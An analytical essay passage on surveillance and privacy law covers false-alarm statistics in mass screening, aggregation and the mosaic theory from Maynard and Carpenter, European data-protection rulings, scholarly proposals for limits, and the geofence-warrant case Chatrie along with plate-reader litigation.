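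Acting on surveillance can also become cheaper. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man blacklisted because he had lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, the city's surveillance system recognised his face at a major intersection, without an officer having to go and find him. It then put his face, name and identity number on a large billboard nearby, with a message that he was untrustworthy.

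Where acting on surveillance requires officers and cells, cheap surveillance may not lead to more arrests, but it can change who gets arrested. Suppose a government can arrest 10,000 people a year. If it can watch only 20,000, it has to arrest half of them to reach that number. If it watches 340 million, it can choose the 10,000 it most wants to arrest and search a year of records for an offence by each of them.

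### Rare targets and false alarms

The best-known technical objection concerns false alarms. *Probability and the War on Terror*, a chapter of *The Flaw of Averages*, describes a baby whose family learned at Minneapolis–St Paul airport in 2004 that he was a suspected terrorist. It then presents a hypothetical population of 300 million that includes 3,000 real terrorists.

Suppose a system detects 99% of those terrorists and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It catches 2,970 terrorists and flags 299,997 innocent people. Its precision, meaning the share of flagged people who are real targets, is

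2,970 / (2,970 + 299,997) ≈ 1%

Better detection hardly helps. Even if the system missed nobody, only 1% of its alarms would be correct, because innocent people set off nearly all of them. For about half its alarms to be correct, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000, the same as the share of terrorists in the population.

That is for a single screening. If the system checked everyone daily and its errors were independent from one day to the next, it would flag about 31% of innocent people at least once in a year. Screening events instead of people would produce even more false alarms. *We're Giving Up Privacy and Getting Little in Return* (Schneier on Security) describes a hypothetical system that sifts a trillion calls, purchases and other events a year for ten terrorist plots. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the police would have 27 million potential plots to investigate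 every day.

A system that combines many clues can still flag innocent people, as Pollanen (2025) shows in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. Suppose the system checks 1,000 suspicious indicators, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. Matching 15 particular indicators by chance is practically impossible, but if the system flags anyone who matches any 15, it flags about 226 innocent people in every million. People under heavier surveillance get more false alerts. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods have 100,000 innocent residents each, and those in one are four times as likely to match each indicator. That neighbourhood gets 23 times as many false alerts.

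Pollanen makes the stronger claim that every such system eventually fails as data accumulate. That depends on the agency keeping its threshold fixed. With 2,000 indicators and a threshold of 15, the formula gives about 83,000 false alerts per million people. If the agency also doubles the threshold to 30, it gives fewer than one. However, with a stricter threshold the agency misses more of the people it is looking for, which Pollanen's model leaves out.

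A more direct remedy, also made possible by cheap AI, is to check every flagged person again. Suppose a second system examines the 303,000 people the first one flagged, detects 99% of the real terrorists, and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent. At the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid for each AI search, this would cost between $300,000 and $1.2 million. It would leave 2,940 terrorists and 3,000 innocent people flagged, raising precision from 1% to about half and making the false alarm objection look much weaker.

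The improvement depends on the two systems making mistakes independently. A sarcastic message that fooled one language model may well fool another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that on one set of benchmarks, when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This agreement is higher among more accurate models, so a better checker may not be more independent. Using a variety of models still improves results overall, as *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes.

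The next table shows how much independence matters. It assumes that the second system still confirms 99% of the real terrorists.

| Share of false alarms the second system repeats | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 3,000 | 49.5% |
| 10% | 30,000 | 8.9% |
| 50% | 150,000 | 1.9% |
| 80% | 240,000 | 1.2% |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of different models. At the error rates in this example, that would mean the second system repeats roughly 80% of the false alarms. The correlation may be weaker when errors are this rare, so the true figure is probably lower. But the agency can't work it out from the results alone, because two systems that agree may both be right or may share a mistake. A check that uses different evidence, such as where the man was when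 he sent the message, is more likely to be independent than another reading of the same words.

People can do the checking as well. Having an agent spend an hour on each of the 303,000 would cost $15 million, which a billion-dollar programme could easily afford. Following each of them covertly for a week would cost $14 billion. So the false alarms are a serious obstacle to full investigations, but much less of one to a quick look at someone's file.

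The European Union screens air passengers' booking records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Even at 99.9% accuracy, the system would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year, according to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025). A person must review each match before the authorities act on it, but the review may not clear every innocent person.

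All of this assumes that the state wants to avoid false alarms. Schneier points out that screening for credit card fraud works partly because the company can resolve a false alarm with a phone call. False alarms can also matter little to a state, however much they harm the people flagged, if no court or newspaper will challenge them. In Xinjiang, ICIJ reports, the system flagged people for praying daily, travelling abroad or often using the back door of their homes. According to the documents, officials were to detain people in almost any circumstance unless they could rule out suspicion.

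In one week of June 2017, according to the bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four parts of southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention. They were temporarily unable to detain 5,508 others. The difficulty of detaining people did limit officials, but they still locked up two-thirds of those on the list within days, and would have done so even if only 1% had been flagged correctly.

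Democracies face more resistance from courts and the press, though the public may resist less than one might hope. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that respondents would accept a system that wrongly flagged 14.7% of air passengers, 147 times the 0.1% rate behind the figure of 500,000. The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in their authorities may explain this, but also wonder whether people find it hard to take account of privacy harms to others.

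## Aggregation: when harmless facts add up to an intrusion

Aggregation combines many weak clues about people. It can lead a system to flag innocent people by mistake, but it can also reveal facts that people never told anyone.

Suppose one adult in 500 in a city is having chemotherapy, and three companies each hold one record about the same man. A car park logged his number plate at a hospital, his phone company logged a call to a wig shop, and a pharmacy logged his purchase of a thermometer and ginger sweets, which people take for nausea. Each record could have an ordinary explanation, since people visit friends in hospital, ring wig shops about a school play and buy thermometers for their children.

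A likelihood ratio, L, measures how many times as often a record of that kind turns up for chemotherapy patients as for other people. The odds start at 1 to 499, and each record multiplies them by its ratio:

odds = (1 / 499) × L<sub>1</sub> × L<sub>2</sub> × L<sub>3</sub>

| Record | Likelihood ratio | Chance of chemotherapy, this record alone | Chance, with the records above it |
|---|---|---|---|
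| Hospital car park | 20 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Call to a wig shop | 25 | 4.8% | 50% |
| Thermometer and ginger sweets | 5 | 1.0% | 83% |

No single record raises the chance above 5%, but together they raise it to 83%. The ratios are invented, and the calculation assumes that the records are independent, so that healthy people who park at the hospital are no more likely than other healthy people to call a wig shop. Even then, one in six people with all three records would be healthy. More records would help to distinguish them from people who are ill. If the car returned every third Tuesday and stopped appearing at the gym, few people would doubt that the driver was ill. The same method can reveal someone's religion from where they park on Fridays, or an affair from two phones that are repeatedly at the same hotel on the same afternoons.

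Detectives have always combined facts about suspects. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, observes that courts used to regard this as good police work and the normal way to build probable cause. So anyone who says aggregation is an intrusion has to explain why it wasn't one before.

### Practical obscurity

The Supreme Court treated aggregation as legally significant in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A journalist and a press freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal record, or rap sheet, of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Most of the information in a rap sheet was already public, but scattered across courthouses. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected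 to invade someone's privacy.

The Court held that the FBI could withhold the rap sheet. In a passage that Kerr quotes, it saw a "vast difference" between records scattered around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". It called the protection that comes from scattering "practical obscurity". Surden later found the same protection in paper court files, but in the rap sheet case a court enforced it.

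The decision protected Medico from journalists but not from the state, because the FBI had already compiled the summary and remained free to use it.

### A month of one man's driving

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied similar reasoning to the police in *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), the case that became *Jones* in the Supreme Court. Jones owned a nightclub, and his co-defendant Maynard managed it. The warrant gave agents ten days to fit a GPS device to Jones's Jeep in the District of Columbia, but they fitted it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. The device reported the Jeep's position every seven seconds when it was moving, and produced over 2,000 pages of data in 28 days. The data helped tie Jones to a house where the police found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

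Judge Douglas Ginsburg avoided applying *Knotts*, which seemed to settle the matter because Jones had driven on public roads where anyone could see him. He relied on the reservation in *Knotts* about "dragnet-type" practices, which was a stretch, as the agents were tracking one suspect. His main argument is stronger. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Privacy Expectations in the Use of GPS Tracking Devices* (2010) emphasises that he changed the question from what others could physically and lawfully do to what a reasonable person expects they "might actually do". A stranger might well see Jones drive to the market, but Ginsburg wrote that the chance of any stranger seeing all his journeys for a month was "essentially nil".

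Ginsburg then explained that the whole month mattered because long surveillance shows what people do repeatedly, what they never do, and in what order they do things. An observer can infer little about a woman from one trip to a gynaecologist, but more if she visits a baby shop a few weeks later. He called the difference one of kind, because no single journey shows what separates "a day in the life" from "a way of life". The court held that the 28 days of tracking were a search, and reversed Jones's conviction.

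Under the mosaic theory, a series of acts, each lawful without a warrant, can together amount to a search. As Ginsburg pointed out, the government had often made the same argument to protect its own secrets, telling courts in national security cases that a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may mean a great deal to someone who knows the related facts.

Chief Judge David Sentelle dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case. He wrote that there was no material difference between the beeper in *Knotts* and the GPS device, and that the panel had relied only on the greater volume of information (D.C. Circuit (2010)). Lawfare quotes his argument that a driver's reasonable expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero."

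Sentelle's claim is wrong about information. The man's three records were nearly worthless separately, and adding up their separate values leaves out the value that came from combining them. But Sentelle was adding up legal rights. If the Fourth Amendment protects facts only one at a time, he is right, and an officer who may lawfully learn each fact may learn them all. The dispute is over whether it also protects what the facts reveal together.

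### From *Jones* to *Carpenter*

In *Jones*, five justices wrote or joined separate opinions sympathetic to the mosaic theory but did not agree on a test. Justice Alito, whose argument from cost is described above, asked whether the tracking went beyond what society expects the police to do for that sort of crime. Justice Sotomayor focused on government power, asking whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn "more or less at will" about their politics, religion and sexual habits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What's the Status of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?* (2012) highlighted this passage on the day of the ruling.

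Ginsburg's, Alito's and Sotomayor's tests can give different answers. Suppose a city announces that its police routinely keep a year of plate reader records on every driver. Under Alito's test, drivers would have less protection, since they would know what to expect. The result under Ginsburg's might not change, because no stranger could keep such records. Under Sotomayor's, the announcement would probably be a reason for alarm.

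*Carpenter v. United States* raised the issue without a physical trespass, since the government installed no tracking device. The FBI was investigating a string of robberies around Detroit and had the phone numbers of several suspects. Phones constantly connect to nearby antennas, and phone companies keep a time-stamped record of which antenna each phone used. Prosecutors obtained these records under a statute that requires less than probable cause. One order sought 152 days of Timothy Carpenter's records from MetroPCS, which produced 127 days. Another sought seven days from Sprint, which produced two, according to UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The government received 12,898 location points in total, about 101 a day (U.S. Supreme Court (2018)). Prosecutors charged Carpenter with six robberies and six firearms offences, and a jury convicted him.

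The Supreme Court held, five to four, that obtaining the records was a search that required a warrant, according to ACLU's *Carpenter v. United States*. Chief Justice Roberts placed the case between two lines of precedent, one about people's movements and one about information they hand to companies. On the first, he drew on Sotomayor. ZwillGen's *Carpenter v. United States* quotes his conclusion that 127 days of records give "an all-encompassing record of the holder's whereabouts", and through it a view of the person's family, political, professional, religious and sexual associations. The records reveal this much partly because each point can be compared with every other. With 12,898 points there are 83 million pairs to compare, and doubling the points roughly quadruples the pairs.

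The government replied that Carpenter had given the information to his phone company, so the third-party doctrine applied, as it had to the dialled numbers in *Smith*. Roberts answered that this argument failed to contend with "the seismic shifts in digital technology" that made it possible to track "not only Carpenter's location but also everyone else's" (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter, 2018). The Court kept the doctrine but refused to extend it to these records, which Inside Privacy considers a substantial limit. Alito, who dissented, saw ordering a company to produce its own records as quite different from secretly tracking a man's car.

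The mosaic reasoning fits the facts of the case only loosely. Prosecutors wanted the records to show that Carpenter's phone was near the robberies, and a few hours of data would have been enough. They had no interest in his religion, but the Court protected him because such records can reveal details of that kind, whether or not anyone had looked for them.

The Court also avoided saying how much data was too much. Dayanim, George and Walker (2018), in *Carpenter v. United States*, read the holding as covering at least requests for seven days or more. That figure seems to come from the order to Sprint more than from a judgment about privacy.

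### The European line

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had considered aggregation a generation earlier. In 1983 the government planned a census that would ask every household about topics including work, housing and commuting. Many people objected, some called for a boycott, and the court suspended the census before ruling on it that December.

None of the questions was very intimate, but the judges reasoned that a computer can store unlimited details about a person, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with other collections into a nearly complete profile that the person cannot adequately check. The sensitivity of a fact therefore depends on what someone can do with it as well as on what it is about. The court held that no data are insignificant any longer under automated processing. It derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of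 human dignity and free development of the personality. Under this right, people in principle decide for themselves who may use their personal data. The state may override that decision only through a clear law, for a definite purpose and no further than necessary.

The court allowed most of the census. It struck down provisions that let officials use the answers to correct local population registers and pass details to other authorities, since people who had answered for statistics would then have been informing on themselves to the local administration. (In 2023 the same court applied these principles to police software that analyses existing files.)

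The EU Court of Justice considered communications records in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). After bombings in Madrid and London, an EU directive had required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said. An Irish campaign group and several thousand Austrians, among others, challenged the rules.

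The judges found that such records, taken as a whole, allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives, including their daily habits, homes, movements and social relationships. They accepted that fighting serious crime was a proper aim and that the records helped. But they declared the directive invalid because it covered people with no connection to any crime, set no firm limits on which officials could see the records, and required no court or independent body to approve access. The records held far more detail than the dialled numbers in *Smith* and covered practically a whole continent.

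European law treats almost any official handling of personal data as an interference that needs a reason, so European judges don't have to decide when a collection of harmless facts becomes an intrusion. An American court must first decide whether the police carried out a search at all. European judges still have to decide whether the reason is good enough, which can be just as hard.

### When does the search begin?

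Kerr thinks that American judges can't answer that question and shouldn't try. He agrees with the aim of the mosaic theory, which he sees as an attempt at equilibrium adjustment, but he objects that Fourth Amendment law depends on examining each police act separately. If an officer moves a stereo to read its serial number and then writes the number down, a court asks separately whether each act was a search. The rules on warrants and on excluding evidence all assume an identifiable act at an identifiable time, and a mosaic has neither.

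He first asks at what stage of surveillance a search occurs. Alito wrote of police who "monitor and catalogue", and Sotomayor of movements "recorded and aggregated", and both phrases suggest that collecting facts isn't enough to count as a search. Perhaps the police must also put them in one database, or analyse them. It is also unclear whether a search occurs if a company collects the facts on its own initiative and the police only analyse them, since the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private companies.

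Then someone has to decide which acts count together. Kerr imagines that the Supreme Court sets the limit for GPS tracking at seven days, and offers cases like these:

| What the police do | Highest count | Lowest count |
|---|---|---|
| Record a car's position for one hour a day over 28 days | 28 days | 28 hours |
| Track a suspect for five days, then for three days a few years later | 8 days | 5 days |
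| State police track for five days, then federal agents for five | 10 days | 5 days |
| Combine six days of GPS, three of phone records and one of watching in person | 10 days | 6 days |

In every row, whether there has been a search depends on the method chosen. A day of tracking can also reveal more or less, since some suspects drive for hours every day and others leave their cars in the garage.

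The most serious difficulty is that an officer has to know in advance whether the tracking will count as a search. Suppose agents track a car for ten days and see the driver commit a crime on day two. Nobody would have called the tracking a search at that point. If it became one after day seven, a court must decide whether to throw out everything, throw out only the last three days, or keep whatever the agents would have learned had they stopped in time. And an officer who stops on day six to be safe may not know that another force tracked the same car in the spring.

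Particularity raises a related problem. Kerr wonders what place a warrant for a mosaic would describe, and suggests, not very seriously, "The world?"

He also attacks the tests themselves, because people know little about how the police work and get much of what they think they know from television. Under Alito's test, a hit series about detectives with advanced gadgets could reduce everyone's constitutional protection, and one about lazy detectives could increase it. This objection also applies to Ginsburg's test, but much less to Sotomayor's, which can treat the government's power as the problem whatever people believe about the police.

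Some of these puzzles are no harder than others that judges handle every week, and vagueness alone is a poor reason to leave people unprotected. But Kerr is right that supporters of the theory had mostly declined to solve them. One group dismissed the puzzles by writing that answering them "is why we have judges". Kerr expects the technology to be obsolete before judges have finished, and fears that legislatures will not act while they wait for the courts. He would prefer courts to rule that each kind of police conduct is either always a search or never one, and let legislatures fill in the rest. His model is *Katz*, in which the Court ruled without asking how many calls the FBI had overheard.

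### Counting hours

Slobogin (2012), in *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society*, took up the challenge by drafting a statute. It defines a search as any government effort to find evidence of unlawful conduct, so the search begins when the officer starts looking. The justification the officer needs changes as the search continues.

| Watching a particular person or place in public | What the police need |
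|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes in total | A legitimate law enforcement aim |
| More than 20 minutes, up to 48 hours | Reasonable suspicion and a court order |
| More than 48 hours | Probable cause and a warrant |

In an emergency, officers can act without the order or the warrant. Slobogin takes his numbers from existing law. Twenty minutes is about as long as the police may hold someone in a street stop, and 48 hours is roughly how long they may hold an arrested person before a judge reviews the case. He answers the charge that the numbers are arbitrary by noting that the Supreme Court sets such limits too. For instance, it has ruled that after two weeks the police may again approach a suspect who asked for a lawyer.

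This completely answers Kerr's question about length, and an officer can comply by keeping track of time. It also answers much of the question about grouping, because breaks don't restart the count and the limits don't depend on the technique, so GPS tracking and watching in person count alike. The provisions don't say whether to add state and federal surveillance together, or whether a device that records for an hour a day for 28 days has run for 28 hours or 28 days. The statute also doesn't deal with sanctions, so it doesn't settle the case of the driver who committed a crime on day two.

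To get records held by companies, the police need probable cause if the records cover more than 48 hours of activity and reasonable suspicion if they cover less. This rule is simple, but it measures aggregation badly. The police need only reasonable suspicion to get records of everything a woman bought, read and searched for over two days, but they need probable cause to get records of two phone calls made three days apart if they ask for them together.

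The statute also restricts officers more than Kerr or the *Jones* justices had in mind. A detective who watches a suspect's door from a parked car would need reasonable suspicion after 20 minutes, even without using any technology. Slobogin accepts this, partly because people in one of his studies rated open observation by a police officer as no less intrusive than an open camera. But expense already limits this kind of stakeout.

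General searches, which look for crime among people who are not yet suspects, follow different rules. A legislature must approve them, the people affected must have had meaningful access to that legislature, and the search must apply to everyone evenly or select people at random. A data-mining programme could single people out only if it produced evidence of crime against at least half of those it selected. The imaginary terrorist screening described earlier, with two independent checks and a precision of 49.5%, would narrowly fail.

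Kerr had seen a draft of Slobogin's proposal and was not persuaded. He noted that it was a statute, so it didn't show how judges could apply the theory to the Constitution. That is fair, and Slobogin says that in many respects his rules go beyond anything the Fourth Amendment requires. His draft shows that it is possible to write workable limits on aggregation, but it also supports Kerr's view that a legislature should write them.

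### Judging the technology

Gray and Citron argue in *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* that people can reasonably expect large quantities of information about them to stay private even when they can't expect it of any single item. They would have courts judge the surveillance technology rather than measure the quantity of information collected in each case. A court should ask whether the technology would make broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible if officers could use it as they pleased. It would consider how much the technology collects, how easily the police can expand its use, and what it costs. Under their approach, if the technology would make such surveillance possible, every use of it is a search, however brief.

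They apply this test to drones, GPS trackers and New York's Domain Awareness System, which in 2012 combined some 3,000 cameras with plate readers and databases. The beeper in *Knotts* passes because officers had to follow it. The test therefore separates the beeper from GPS, as Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule does, but it doesn't require cost figures.

This approach answers most of Kerr's questions. Nobody has to count days or decide which to add together, and officers know what the law requires once a court has ruled on the device. Gray and Citron compare mosaics to snowflakes because each would need its own lawsuit, whereas a court needs to classify a technology only once. They expect some close cases, and they expect police forces to alter devices slightly to escape a ruling. They would therefore classify devices by what they do. This will work better for trackers than for general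 software, because the same language model can summarise one witness statement or a million phone calls.

Gray and Citron's test gains this clarity by no longer protecting people from aggregation as such. Under the test, officers who build up a complete picture of someone's life by ordinary legwork have not carried out a search. Gray and Citron accept that result because legwork is too expensive to produce a surveillance state. Their reasoning makes sense if the danger is the state's power over everyone, but much less sense from the perspective of the person the officers chose to investigate.

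In practice their position is close to Kerr's fallback, since both would always treat some techniques as searches and leave police free to use others. The Supreme Court may be heading the same way, since it found in *Chatrie* that obtaining only two hours of phone location history was a search.

The proposals would still give the chemotherapy patient different levels of protection. Kerr would ask whether obtaining any one of the patient's three records was a search, and if none was, the Fourth Amendment would not protect him. Under Slobogin's statute, a single request for records spread over the month would need probable cause, but the police might need only reasonable suspicion if they asked each company for one day at a time. Gray and Citron would probably protect him from software that automatically joined the records for a whole city, but they would not protect him from a detective who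 rang the car park, the phone company and the pharmacy.

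## Searching a record of everyone

Leroy Knotts warned the Supreme Court that if the police could follow a beeper without a warrant, they could watch any citizen 24 hours a day. Justice Rehnquist replied that if such "dragnet-type" practices ever occurred, the Court could decide then whether "different constitutional principles" applied. He didn't explain what he meant by a dragnet. Judge Ginsburg later took the phrase to cover four weeks of tracking one suspect, but it more naturally describes surveillance of everyone.

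The mosaic theory is about how much the police learn about one person, while the argument from scale is about the state's access to a record of practically everyone, even if it looks up very little. A detective who follows one man for a year builds a full picture of his life but gains no power over anyone else. An officer who uses a national database to find out where one woman was at noon last Tuesday learns a single fact, but could have looked up any other driver in the country.

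Covering everybody can't be enough to make a record objectionable. American police routinely look up number plates in registration records, and hardly anyone minds. The argument only makes sense for records of what people did. The best objection to such a record, even if nobody opens it, is probably that officials can choose later whom to look at, so everyone in it depends on their restraint.

### Baltimore from the air

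Baltimore's police hired a company to photograph the city from planes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026), the cameras covered about 90% of the city for some twelve hours a day. The company kept the images for 45 days, or longer if a legal case needed them. The contract required people and cars to appear only as blurred dots, although the cameras could capture more detail.

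A local campaign group, Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, sued with other residents. The city ended the flights after "mixed results", but the case continued because the police still held some of the images. In 2021 a narrow majority of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, held that looking at the images was a search, and that doing it without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The judges compared the programme to putting an ankle monitor on everyone in the city, at least outdoors and in daylight. Blurring the dots didn't keep people anonymous, since the police could work out who they were from other information, such as the house a dot left every morning.

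The majority accepted that people expect security cameras in the street and that an officer might tail them for a while, but recording everyone's movements for 45 days went beyond that. The reasoning doesn't separate aggregation (45 days of movements) from scale (everyone). Most of the opinion's language comes from the mosaic theory, but the residents objected to the creation of a searchable record of the city, not to any particular image or deduction.

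Judge Harvie Wilkinson dissented, arguing that courts should let cities experiment with solutions to their own problems. His argument carries some weight in a city with one of the worst murder rates in the country. But residents could opt out of this experiment only by staying indoors until dark.

### Nineteen phones near a credit union

On 20 May 2019 a man walked into a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, handed a teller a note demanding $100,000, then drew a gun and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and security footage showed that he had come from the corner of a nearby church, apparently talking on a phone. More than three weeks later the police had learned nothing else, so they applied for a geofence warrant. This kind of warrant orders a company to reveal which phones were in a given area at a given time.

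They sent it to Google. More than 500 million people had turned on its Location History feature, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, even when nobody was using it. The Supreme Court compared these logs with the phone company records in *Carpenter*, and the two differ greatly in precision.

| | Phone company records (*Carpenter*) | Google Location History (*Chatrie*) |
|---|---|---|
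| Average points per day | 101 | 720 |
| Precision | A sector of 1/8 to 4 square miles | About 20 metres |
| Floor of a building | No | Yes, by estimating height |
| Points the police obtained on the defendant | 12,898 | About 60 |

The sectors in *Carpenter* covered between 260 and 8,200 times the area of a circle with a 20-metre radius. The figure of 60 location points assumes one every two minutes for two hours. The police located Okello Chatrie far more precisely than Timothy Carpenter, but for a tiny fraction of the time.

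The warrant set out three steps.

| Step | What Google handed over | Period | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations without names, within 150 metres of the credit union | 4:20 to 5:20 pm | 19 |
| 2 | Locations without names, anywhere | 3:50 to 5:50 pm | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | | 3 |

Chatrie was one of the three. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. This was good detective work on a case that had gone cold. But Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a separate opinion that the officers had first asked for the extra data and the names of all 19 users, and that they narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The warrant did not require them to narrow it. Of the nine phones they followed outside the circle, three led to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

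Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The 2020 figure is over six times the number of wiretaps that American judges authorised in 2025, although the police needed a judge's approval for both. The elevenfold rise suggests that requiring a warrant won't by itself keep a method rare when each use takes the police little more than paperwork. It doesn't prove that low cost drove the rise, because any useful new tool spreads quickly at first. Nobody seems to know how often the method works.

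### Why two hours was enough

The government argued that obtaining two hours of location data reveals too little to count as a search. *Carpenter* had left that possibility open for anything under seven days. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the argument for several reasons, some stronger than others.

She first argued that even a short period can reveal something private, such as a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer. A geofence also lets the police start from a place, so they could draw one around a gun show or a political rally and see who came.

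Kagan also wrote that Fourth Amendment protection has never depended on how much the police find. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the hall rug has still searched the house, and in *Katz* the FBI recorded just 18 minutes of talk. This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because the rug is inside a house, which the Amendment names, and following a car for hours wasn't a search in *Knotts*. Kagan still had to show why looking up a phone was a search.

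Her point about the database fills the gap. The police picked their two hours from a complete record, after they knew which two hours mattered. Limiting the request to that window was convenient for them but did little to protect anyone else. Kagan sees the danger in the government's access to all of a phone user's movements, which gives it "a virtual panopticon", named after the prison design in which a guard can look into any cell at any time.

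This also answers Justice Gorsuch's question of why a digital search should be worse than an officer tailing Chatrie for the same two hours. At Bankston and Soltani's prices, a two-hour tail with five cars costs $550, and tailing all 19 phone users would have cost $10,450. A police force could afford that, but it would have had to start the tails before the robbery.

The decision is hard to reconcile with the view that police conduct a search only when they collect a large quantity of data. In *Jones*, Justice Alito had accepted short-term tracking and objected to four weeks of it. After *Chatrie*, the length of tracking doesn't matter when the police draw on a record of everyone's phones, though it may still matter for other methods. Agents who fit a GPS device to one suspect's car collect nothing about anybody else, so the objection to GPS tracking presumably still depends on how long it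 lasts.

Kagan used some of Orin Kerr's puzzles about the mosaic theory to reject an exemption for small quantities of data. If six hours were exempt, she asked, could an officer request 6 am to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 pm? Would state and federal investigators get six hours each? Kerr thought such questions counted against measuring surveillance by quantity at all. Kagan's rule does avoid them for phone location data.

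The government conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan replied that officers can't know in advance what they will find, so whether they are conducting a search can't depend on what they find.

Kagan also refused to apply the third-party doctrine. Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn on Location History and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The government answered that only about a third of account holders had turned it on, and conceded that the case would be much closer if 80% had. That approach would make people's rights depend on an app's popularity, which she thought unworkable.

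### Gorsuch, Alito and Barrett

Gorsuch agreed that the police had carried out a search, but he would have decided the case on property grounds. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "effects", and he considered Chatrie's location log to be one of them. Google's terms described the log as the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. He could own the log while Google stored it, just as someone who leaves a dog with a neighbour still owns the dog. The number of other people in the database makes no difference under Gorsuch's approach. It would protect a diary that a company kept for a single customer, but probably not drivers, who don't own the photographs that plate readers take of their cars.

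Alito dissented, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He denied that Chatrie owned the facts about where he had been. If Chatrie had written a private memoir about his crimes, Alito argued, the police could have asked the proofreader whether he was at the credit union. He also thought that two hours was too short, that the circle centred on a public place, and that Chatrie had chosen to use the service. And he complained that the Court was issuing an advisory opinion, since the officers had relied on a judge's warrant in good faith and the evidence would almost certainly stand. (Google has since moved the data onto users' phones, so it can no longer answer such warrants.)

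Alito's best point concerns banks, whose records also cover nearly everyone and reach back for years. They can show which church a customer gives to and which clinic she pays, and police can still get them without a warrant under *Miller*. Alito also asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. Kagan relied on *Carpenter*, in which the Court called phone location "qualitatively different" from bank records. That distinction was more plausible for the cheques and deposit slips in *Miller* than it is for a modern card account. If *Chatrie* is right because of scale, it is hard to see why *Miller* is still good law.

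Barrett wrote one separate paragraph. She did not object to *Carpenter* or to the decision to hear the case, but she thought Chatrie could not reasonably expect privacy in data about his public movements that he had voluntarily given to Google.

### What *Chatrie* left open

The Supreme Court decided only that there was a search, and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Chatrie calls the first step a general warrant, the kind of unlimited authority to rummage that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have immediately held the second and third steps invalid because officers, not a judge, chose whom to pursue.

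Much depends on what the police must have probable cause to believe. If the robber was among the 19 users, each had about a 5% chance of being the robber before the police looked at how the phones had moved. That chance was 11% with nine users left and 33% with three. The government argues that it needed only good reason to think that Google held information that would help solve the crime, and it clearly had that. But the police would have the same reason after almost any crime near people with phones, so if that is enough, requiring a warrant will limit such searches very little.

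Judges could also rule that no warrant can lawfully authorise a particular method, in which case calling it a search would come close to banning it. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Chatrie* in ruling that warrants for tower dumps, which reveal every phone that connected to a mast, are unconstitutional general warrants.

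NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that it is still unclear whether anyone can draft a valid geofence warrant, or a valid warrant requiring Google to identify who searched for certain words. Many other companies also hold location data. Starbucks, for instance, collects precise locations through its app, and the police would now normally need a warrant to get them.

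### The split over plate readers

Plate readers are a harder test of the argument from scale than phones are. They record everyone who drives past, but they capture only cars, only on public roads and only at certain points. Until October 2026 nearly every court had held that searching their records was not a search in the constitutional sense. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* (2024) reports that a federal judge in Virginia reached that conclusion in 2024, in a case where the database held three photographs of the suspect's car from a 30-day period. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio also ruled for the police in a robbery case, but its *Opinion and Order* said the case presented a "close and difficult constitutional question".

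The most detailed ruling in favor of the police is *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, from January 2026. Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued over Norfolk's 176 Flock cameras, which had photographed Schmidt's car 475 times and Arrington's 325 times in four and a half months (WHRO, 2026). Judge Mark Davis held that they could challenge the recording, because the cameras were recording them, but not searches of the database, because the police had never looked them up outside the lawsuit. He still considered what such a search could have revealed, and found it too little to support their claim.

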